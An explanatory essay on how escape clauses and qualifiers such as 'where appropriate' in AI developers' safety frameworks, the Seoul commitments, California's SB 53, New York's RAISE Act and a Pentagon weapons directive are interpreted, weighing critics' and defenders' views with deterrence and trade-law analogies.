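# How escape clauses in AI safety commitments are interpreted in practice

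## What escape clauses are and where AI safety commitments contain them

An escape clause is a provision that lets a party lawfully do less than its duty says. Many are qualifiers, words that limit a duty, such as "where appropriate". Others are exceptions, waivers or powers to amend. Escape clauses are common in treaties, contracts and environmental statutes, and AI developers and governments also use them in their AI safety commitments. An ordinary example is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, which explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. One sentence begins, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".

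The duty in that sentence is to estimate risks by tier. A tier describes what a model can do or help someone do. In the highest of the three tiers for cyberattacks, for instance, a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. Because "we estimate" is in the present tense, a reader could take it as a description of current practice or as a promise. Some developers choose weaker verbs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison includes a passage in which xAI lists procedures it "may utilize". That wording doesn't commit xAI to using them, so the company hardly needs an escape clause there.

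A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force. OpenAI's sentence doesn't contain one, so a reader has to look for it in the definitions, where OpenAI defines systemic risks as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The process covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. In other commitments, the trigger is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards are required.

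The qualifier "where appropriate and practicable" sets two conditions, and the company is released from the duty if either one fails. It is unclear whether the qualifier excuses OpenAI from estimating a risk at all or only from using tiers to do it, in which case the company would still have to make an estimate by some other method. The difference matters because OpenAI names four categories of systemic risk but describes tiers for only three: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, it calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may suit the problem better. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, starts from measurable tiers "for each identified systemic risk", in the wording that METR reproduces.

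Whether the gap is a breach depends on who decides if the conditions hold. The sentence doesn't specify who, so OpenAI decides first. A clause is called self-judging when the party it binds decides whether its conditions are met. But OpenAI also presents the framework as its compliance document under a Californian statute and the EU Code, so Californian and EU officials may later interpret the same four words with other purposes in mind.

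### Six kinds of escape clause

Feasibility clauses release a party from what it cannot do, or could do only with excessive expense or effort. When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains in a model, it records its reasons, drawing on recommendations from outside experts "as available and appropriate". Whether an expert was available is at least partly a question of fact, which an outsider could in principle check. The best-known phrase of this kind, "to the maximum extent practicable", comes mainly from US statutes and executive orders. AI texts mostly use related terms, such as "practicable" or "technically feasible", so court decisions about the full phrase apply to them only by analogy.

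Appropriateness is harder to check, since it concerns what a party ought to do. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of promises by sixteen AI companies, contains the phrase "as appropriate" four times. The companies promised without qualification to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". The phrase there affects whether a company has to do those earlier assessments at all. Amazon writes in its framework, in a passage METR quotes, that it "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. Amazon therefore has to apply some safeguards, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how much it has to do.

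A party can also escape through the definition of a duty's trigger, even when the duty itself contains no softening words. The firmest promise made at Seoul is of this type. The companies committed not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. OpenAI makes that assessment by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Companies can use this discretion cautiously. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This kind of escape clause may matter most, but a search for words like "appropriate" would miss it.

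Other commitments can weaken because of what third parties do. The clearest example is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model. Meta's framework has a less obvious version, with thresholds that, as METR quotes them, depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If "frontier AI" means the single model under test, a rival's release of an equally capable model could mean that the tested model no longer meets the threshold, but the release changes nothing if the term means the whole class of such models. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed date. For one of its tiers on biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so newer products from rivals do not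 affect the threshold.

A waiver is a recorded decision by a named official to release someone from a duty in a particular case. The standard example is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), which requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The trade news site Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive one or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this among the Directive's "significant loopholes". Still, unlike the phrase "as appropriate", the waiver requires an identifiable person to make a decision.

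Finally, a company may keep the power to amend its own commitment. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain changes in public updates. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so the public learns of a change after it has taken effect. This power is broader than a qualifier because a company that finds a duty too burdensome can remove it and still comply fully with the rest.

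### The texts and their legal force

Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will assess and limit severe risks, began as a voluntary practice in September 2023. The Seoul commitments, announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments on May 21, 2024, made them a shared expectation. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit in France, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also agreed to be open about all this "except insofar as" openness would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is one of the few limits on how vague a threshold may be.

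The Seoul commitments are explicitly "voluntary", and the text includes no penalty for breaking them. Compliance was partial even with the basic promise to publish a safety framework. METR's December 2025 list of twelve published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen signatories but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

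California then gave the frameworks some legal force. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The duty to follow a framework and the penalty apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

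The attorney general largely enforces the company's own wording, including its qualifiers. A developer that has promised to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable" must do so only where that condition is met, but a public official, and eventually a judge, may now disagree with the company about where that is. Politics helps explain this design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine state, international and industry texts, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

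New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same duty to publish a framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has had to comply with it.

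In the European Union, the legislature wrote the qualifiers itself. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, binds developers directly, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives signatories more detail on how to meet their duties under the Act. CSIS concluded that the regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the American state laws. A company can dispute how the Act should be interpreted, but it cannot amend the Act when a duty becomes expensive.

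Directive 3000.09 is an internal order of the U.S. Department of Defense. It has been in force since January 25, 2023, and binds the whole department, including the military services. Its central requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department wrote the phrase, applies it and can replace it. A 2026 presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the Directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

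### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what a party must do. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves someone to decide that later, based on the facts of the case. Most qualifiers in AI commitments are standards, or turn a rule into one. The State of California and the New York State Senate both use a rule to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone with the figures can apply this rule, and a developer knows before training starts whether it will be covered. But the threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and it becomes outdated as training methods improve.

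A standard such as "appropriate safeguards" does not go out of date and can cover dangers nobody foresaw, but a developer cannot be sure beforehand what it requires, and an outsider may struggle to show afterwards that the developer fell short. Drafters often combine standards with rules. The EU sets a computing threshold but also lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes. In Directive 3000.09, by contrast, the standard allows exceptions to the rule. Particular officials must approve a weapon at two fixed stages, but this requirement can be waived for "urgent military need", so how often it applies depends on how broadly the Deputy Secretary interprets that phrase.

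## The view that qualifiers let developers define away their duties

Critics of safety frameworks argue that a developer can use qualifiers to narrow a duty until obeying it requires no sacrifice. The developer writes the duty, runs the tests and keeps much of the evidence private. It then decides whether words such as "appropriate" or "practicable" excuse it from the duty, often when a model is nearly ready and it knows what it would sacrifice by complying. This can go wrong even if everyone at the company acts in good faith, because vague wording tends to support several defensible readings, and people under pressure to launch will be drawn to the one that lets them.

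In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. But it exempted "safety-enhancing development", and it could continue other work if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, pointed out that OpenAI had described training on human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots, as its main method of aligning AI with human values. If such training counted as safety-enhancing, they could not tell which training methods the promise ruled out. They called the promise "effectively toothless". Their argument relies only on the text, so it establishes what the clause allowed but not what OpenAI would have done.

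Developers also gain freedom from controlling the evidence. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor result can't prove that the ability is absent, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out. As Collman and colleagues put it, evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. The developer has to judge how far the model's abilities might exceed that bound, and outsiders without the same access can't check that judgment.

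Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky also said that, in his view, Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence that the incentive exists, and if he is right about the calls, it is also evidence that people can resist it.

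### Evading, ignoring and changing the rules

Gallagher's article presents findings from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. It sorts the failures into three patterns.

A company evades a rule when it leaves the text unchanged but interprets it so that the duty does not apply. OpenAI, for example, answered critics of one release by calling its own wording ambiguous, and Google relied on an earlier model's evaluations for an upgraded product. This is the pattern that depends most on qualifiers and loosely defined triggers.

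Ignoring a rule means acting against its plain words. Gallagher's example is xAI, which released a model that had failed the company's own honesty threshold. But xAI said the threshold did not cover a model designed for coding, so whether the company evaded the rule or ignored it depends on how plausible one finds that excuse.

In the last pattern, the developer changes the rule itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Gallagher considers this the most important case because current laws do not address it. Anthropic had also published a separate document to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. By Gallagher's account, this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards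 to them, so the detailed promises remained voluntary and little was enforceable.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, when people commonly called such frameworks "responsible scaling policies". They argued that training a leading model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and on the firms that supply its computing power. Those backers expect returns and can take their support to a rival. Even a company founded for safety must therefore behave much like any other profit-seeking company to stay among the leaders. Since nobody outside the company could force it to keep its policy, they concluded that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

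Hermle and Leicht doubted that public pressure would fill the gap, and observed that Meta had no such policy and did not seem to suffer for it. Meta published one in February 2025, after promising to at Seoul, so pressure could at least produce a policy. Anthropic's reversal fits their prediction better. Whether the word "easily" was right is harder to judge. Anthropic kept some form of the pause commitment for more than two years, but that counts against Hermle and Leicht only if the commitment was hard to keep during that time.

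### What a $1 million penalty can deter

Hermle and Leicht wrote before SB 53 required large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

Suppose a developer can either launch a model now by reading a qualifier generously or comply in full at an extra cost of C. Let P be the penalty for a violation, and let q be the probability that an outside reader rejects the company's interpretation and gets the penalty imposed. For that to happen under SB 53, the California attorney general has to learn of the decision, bring a case and persuade a court. The expected penalty is qP, so the law alone gives a company that weighs only money a reason to comply only when C is less than qP.

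SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, so with an illustrative q of 0.3, the expected penalty is at most $300,000. It may well be lower, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

The law's financial threat is strongest against the smallest companies it covers. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. If delaying a launch by a week cost a company of that size 1 percent of the week's revenue, C would be about $3.8 million, or nearly 13 times the expected penalty. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the same delay would cost about $96,000, and the penalty could deter it.

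California's legislators had considered a stronger version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Audits would probably have raised q, since an auditor can find a doubtful interpretation that the attorney general would never hear about. The table is based on the assumption that audits would have doubled q.

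| Case | Expected loss | More than a $3.8 million delay? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted, q = 0.3 | $0.3 million | No |
| Audits double q to 0.6 | $0.6 million | No |
| $10 million maximum, q = 0.3 | $3 million | No |
| $10 million maximum and audits | $6 million | Yes |
| SB 53, with 13 violations from one decision | $3.9 million | Yes |
| SB 53, plus a $50 million loss of reputation | $15.3 million | Yes |

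The penalty applies "per violation", but the clause doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each day of a non-compliant release as a separate violation, the expected penalty would exceed the cost of the delay in this example after 13 days. If it treated the whole release as one violation, the expected penalty would stay at $300,000. Repeated violations also wouldn't change the comparison if the company saved another $3.8 million each time, because the gain would grow along with the penalty.

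Reputation makes the largest difference and is the hardest to estimate. A loss of $50 million is less than 0.01 percent of the $730 billion at which Gallagher says investors valued OpenAI, so even slight damage to a company's standing could matter more than the fine. A company can suffer that damage without a court case if journalists or customers reject its interpretation. But the loss may be close to zero if customers don't follow such disputes or if every rival behaves the same way.

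The value of q is just as uncertain. ARI, a US advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic means of verification and that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It expected enforcement only in "fairly egregious cases". If that is right, 0.3 is too high for a dispute over the word "appropriate". But the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excuses only false statements about compliance made reasonably and in good faith, not failures to comply, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still face a penalty.

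A developer can avoid the problem in future by rewriting its framework, because the law requires it to justify a material change publicly but sets no standard for the justification. ARI made the same complaint about the original text, arguing that a company could lawfully publish a framework in which it promised to do almost nothing.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

The broadest evidence for the critics' view comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50 percent if it gave decent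 information with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will", so qualifiers directly lowered the scores. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

In the March 2026 version, scores range from 34 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI down to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion.

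If companies wrote vaguely only because nobody yet knew what to promise, the best provisions would be almost as weak as the typical ones. This is roughly true of risk analysis, where the combined best score is 28 percent and the median is 17 percent. In governance, however, the combined best score is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Companies in other industries have long used risk committees and audits, and where most AI developers had made a weak governance commitment or none, at least one had usually made a firm one.

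There are reasons to be cautious about the 51 percent. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall and scored highest for its risk committee and external audits, so the combined score may partly reflect SaferAI's own drafting preferences.

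The finding about vagueness is more reliable because readers can check it against the quoted wording. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (added help to someone planning an attack) without specifying how much help is meaningful. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could get around them. Stelling and colleagues concluded that commitments this vague make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. In the deterrence example, vagueness lowers q.

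Some texts also became vaguer between versions. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". Google DeepMind first illustrated one threshold for AI-assisted research with the example of doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, and later replaced those figures with "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that a company may have learned its first wording was badly calibrated.

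Several developers have updated their frameworks since that scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used four indicators instead of the earlier study's 65 criteria, so its grades can't show whether the texts have improved since then. Its reviewers found the newer frameworks fuller but wrote that they still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

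### From vague text to unsafe conduct

These scores are based only on published frameworks and don't measure how companies behaved. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer with careful but unpublished practices could score below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had committed to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn a high mark for a precise threshold that it had set far too high.

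The Midas Project's cases are about conduct, but the group looks for violations, so its collection will mostly leave out cases where companies complied. Measuring how often developers define away their duties would also require counting the times a framework led a company to delay a model or pay for safeguards it would otherwise have skipped. Nobody has a full count, and companies have little reason to publicize a launch that never happened.

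Critics can reply that the public should not have to take safe conduct on trust, and that a promise nobody can check is of little use even if the company keeps it. The study of twelve frameworks supports this narrower claim well, because qualifiers and undefined thresholds make breaches hard to prove. The critics' original, broader claim that companies use them to escape burdensome duties depends on the details of particular disputes.

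Karnofsky's account also suggests that deleting the qualifiers may not solve the problem. The pressure he described came from an unusually firm commitment, which made it harder to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Stricter duties can shift the argument from what a company must do to whether its duty has been triggered, and the company still controls most of the evidence about that. Gallagher proposes that an outside body write the standards, much as American companies follow accounting rules they did not draft. Gallagher thinks independent audits would not be enough, because an auditor who checked a company against a sufficiently thin framework would probably find that it had complied.

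## The view that safety commitments need flexible wording

Some people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously defend open wording. They argue that nobody writing a commitment today can know what a model two years from now will need, and that an overly firm promise can make a developer less candid or lead it to drop the promise. These are good arguments, but they depend on conditions that many existing escape clauses don't meet.

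### Safeguards for models that do not exist yet

When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks on their own, as Anthropic (2026) noted when explaining why it rewrote the framework. The first version sorted safeguards into numbered levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because Anthropic found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

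Louis Kaplow's classic economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work in advance for a rule, so a rule tends to take more effort to write than a standard but less each time someone applies it.

Suppose a rule takes R units of effort to write and r per case to apply, while a standard takes S to write and s per case to apply. Over n cases, the rule takes less total effort when R + nr < S + ns. If s > r, this happens when n > (R − S)/(s − r).

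In an invented example, an agency would need $10 million of research to write a detailed rule on safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, and $0.1 million to apply it to each model. A standard requiring "reasonable safeguards" might cost $1 million to write and another $1 million to apply to each model, since the developer and the agency must work out each time what is reasonable. The two cost the same at ten models, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. If eight models a year need the safeguards and the rule lasts three years, the rule costs $12.4 million and the standard costs $25 million. But if the technology changes so fast that the agency has to redo its research every year, the rule costs $32.4 million and the standard is cheaper.

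Advanced AI resembles the last case, with few developers and safeguards that quickly become outdated. But Kaplow assumed that a court or agency would eventually give the standard its content. A developer that applies its own standard might spend only $0.1 million per model, which would bring the three-year cost down to $3.4 million. That figure is low only because nobody pays to check the developer's interpretation and because it leaves out the harm from a wrong one. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can dispute a company's interpretation in court, which partly restores Kaplow's assumption, but a purely voluntary framework has no outside party who can do this.

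The levels Anthropic left undefined illustrate the danger. The company wrote that it could have defined levels 4 and 5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. If it had chosen the easy definitions anyway, outsiders would have found little in the text to support an objection.

Uncertainty about technology also justifies only some of the vagueness in existing commitments. A developer may not know how to secure a far more capable model, but it can still say who will decide, by what date and what they will publish. It can also promise audits and a risk committee before the technical questions are settled.

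### Pressure on the people who judge a threshold

Karnofsky objected more to the thresholds in Anthropic's old framework than to its safeguards. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such frameworks, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In a February 2026 account, he explained why he had spent about a year pushing for the change.

Karnofsky credited the old framework with some improvements. Level 3 required Anthropic to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams had to work together to build filters into the company's products, deal with complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, and rule on customers' requests for exemptions. He believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the framework, but he is unsure whether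 the result was worth the effort.

People generally understood the next level to require protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls its highest security standard "currently not possible".

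Karnofsky said the prospect of such a pause created pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He also felt pressure when Anthropic judged whether its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He thought a pause by one company would bring the public little benefit. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. GovAI describes the same incentive and notes that it could mislead the public about the risk.

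For example, a company that cares only about money might expect to lose $10 billion if it stays silent about a model that turns out to be dangerous. If declaring the danger costs $1 billion, the company will declare it once it puts the probability of danger above 10 percent. If declaring the danger means a pause that costs $8 billion, the company will wait until that probability is above 80 percent.

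The evidence may never become that strong. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

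In May 2025 Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that they were necessary. This supports Karnofsky's view that the company's judgments were reasonable. However, Anthropic says it could introduce those safeguards at reasonable cost, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would have judged a model if caution had required a pause of several years.

Karnofsky was also defending a change he had led at the company that employs him. Even if the pressure would eventually have produced a bad decision, Anthropic could have responded by giving the judgment to someone with nothing to lose from a delayed launch. Karnofsky favors outside review but considers it hard to arrange, because few organizations have both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic's staff. He also thinks the company would struggle to rebut an unreasonable verdict in public when the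 evidence was confidential.

Part of Karnofsky's account counts against vague wording. Some people thought the level 3 security standard was meant to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, while others thought it excluded that threat. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic for the time available, and thinks the company probably met the looser one even without the most prominent of its new controls. The staff were therefore working toward a standard whose difficulty depended on how people read it.

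Karnofsky concluded that a company should set specific goals that are ambitious but achievable, and should not bind itself to halt development if it misses one. This leaves the consequences of missing a goal flexible, but the goal can still be worded precisely. A phrase like "where appropriate" makes the goal itself vague, so a failure is harder to see.

Softer consequences also have a drawback. GovAI argues that if a company publishes a report admitting unacceptable risk but releases the model anyway, it will cause less alarm than a pause would. The public may get a more honest assessment but less action. GovAI's researchers still preferred this to a promise the company would not keep, though they warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

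### Exits that carry a cost

A commitment with an escape clause may also attract parties that would refuse a strict one, and may survive a crisis that would otherwise end it. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) develops this argument for trade agreements, most of which let a country temporarily suspend its concessions.

In their model, two countries repeatedly choose how much to protect their own industries. Both do better if both keep trade open, but each is tempted to cheat. In every period, a shock, such as an unexpected fall in foreign prices, changes how hard domestic firms push for protection. Leaders know the pressure they face now but not what they or the other country will face later. Before trading begins, the countries bargain over a penalty for using the escape clause. A government under severe pressure can then protect an industry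 for one period, publicly pay the penalty and return to cooperation without the other country retaliating.

The size of the penalty is crucial. Suppose that protecting an industry is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 12 in a crisis, and that the government would lose future trade worth 10 if it left the agreement.

| Penalty for using the escape clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
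|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Complies | Uses the clause, then returns |
| 11 | Complies | Leaves the agreement |

With a penalty of 1, the government uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves almost nothing. With a penalty of 11, it would gain 1 by using the clause in a crisis but 2 by leaving the agreement, so it leaves. With the middle penalty, the government complies most of the time and the agreement survives. Rosendorff and Milner show that negotiators in their model will choose a moderate penalty. They also argue that countries reach agreement more easily when an exit exists, because the initial bargain no longer fixes everyone's gains forever.

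This result supports escape clauses that impose a burden on the party using them, and most qualifiers in AI commitments impose none. A developer that decides an assessment isn't "appropriate" doesn't have to announce the decision, compensate anyone or promise to resume. In the trade model, the agreement's institutions also verify that a country has used the clause and accepted the burden, but nobody can verify this when a developer privately interprets a word like "appropriate".

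METR's original 2023 proposal was closer to the model. METR suggested that a developer might continue despite unsafe conditions if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Such an admission could do the developer serious harm. Karnofsky came to doubt this, and predicted that if a company invoked such a clause in the political climate of early 2026, nobody would be concerned or do anything.

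Trade law also suggests that when a text offers several ways out of a commitment, parties will favor the least demanding one. A country that uses the main escape clause in the world trade rules has to negotiate compensation for the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. It can often avoid this by accusing the exporters of unfair pricing, and Rosendorff and Milner report that other economists call such complaints a "poor man's" escape clause. Similarly, if an AI developer must make a public admission to use a formal exception, but can quietly judge that its model falls below the threshold, it has good reason to do the latter. Making one way out more demanding won't help much unless the easier ones are closed too.

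The comparison with trade agreements has limits. Each country tolerates the other's use of an escape clause because it may want to use the clause itself one day, but members of the public who bear the risk from an AI model have no such clause to use. Some AI releases are also harder to reverse than a tariff, which a government can remove after a year. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published.

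### Laws that leave the safeguards open

California's legislative history seems to offer only limited support for the claim that flexible texts succeed where strict ones fail. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models, and signed SB 53, which concentrates on disclosure, in September 2025. Liability was a major difference between the bills, and it has little to do with qualifiers. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, technology companies were still quietly resisting SB 53, the weaker bill. A law also binds companies without their consent, so the argument for an escape clause that attracts participants is weaker here than for a treaty.

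Defenders of SB 53 make a better argument, that the state should learn before it prescribes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency and building up evidence. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge. In Kaplow's terms, California is putting off the work of writing detailed rules until it has seen enough cases to make that work easier. Karnofsky likewise expects governments to find it much easier to require a practice that developers have already shown to be workable.

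This works only if the duties to disclose are firmer than the duties to protect. Some of SB 53's disclosure duties are firm, such as the requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But developers must send summaries of the risks from models they use internally every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer" (quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The developer proposes the timetable, although "reasonable" gives officials some basis for objecting to a very slow one. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the office publishes only an annual summary without names, so the state may learn a good deal more than outside researchers.

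Learning about a danger also does not guarantee being able to act on it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use without the law requiring it to reduce that risk, unless, presumably, its own framework does. ARI also objects that the law has no emergency response mechanism and is hard to adapt as the technology changes. Developers therefore have most of the flexibility, since a company can rewrite its framework by publishing a justification, while a state that wants stronger safeguards has to pass another law.

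## The view that the interpreter matters more than the wording

On a third view, critics and defenders of escape clauses both overestimate what wording can do by itself. Critics want tighter wording, while defenders want room to adapt. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" may require little of a developer whose own managers decide what is appropriate. It could require much more if the decision fell to a judge who had seen the company's internal test results and could fine it. People who take this view ask who interprets a clause, what evidence the interpreter can see, and what happens if the interpreter disagrees with the company.

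Self-judging clauses are the hardest case for this view because they seem to leave an outside interpreter with nothing to decide. The best-known example comes from trade law.

### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, limits how members may restrict one another's trade. Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

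The words "which it considers" clearly let a member judge part of its own case, but the treaty doesn't specify how much. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel had to decide this in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From January 2016 Russia made this cargo enter from Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine, and from July it banned some goods from crossing without special permission. Russia replied that it was protecting its security and that the panel had no power to review that claim. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the panel could not review the claim.

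The WTO panel disagreed, reasoning that the treaty lists particular circumstances to limit each member's discretion, and that the list would not do this if members could decide for themselves whether their actions qualified. The panel therefore treated the existence of an emergency as an objective fact that it had to determine itself, and said that an ordinary political or economic dispute would not be enough.

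The panel held that a member can define its own security interests but must do so in good faith. The member must describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also be at least a plausible way to protect those interests. If it meets these conditions, it alone decides whether the measures are necessary.

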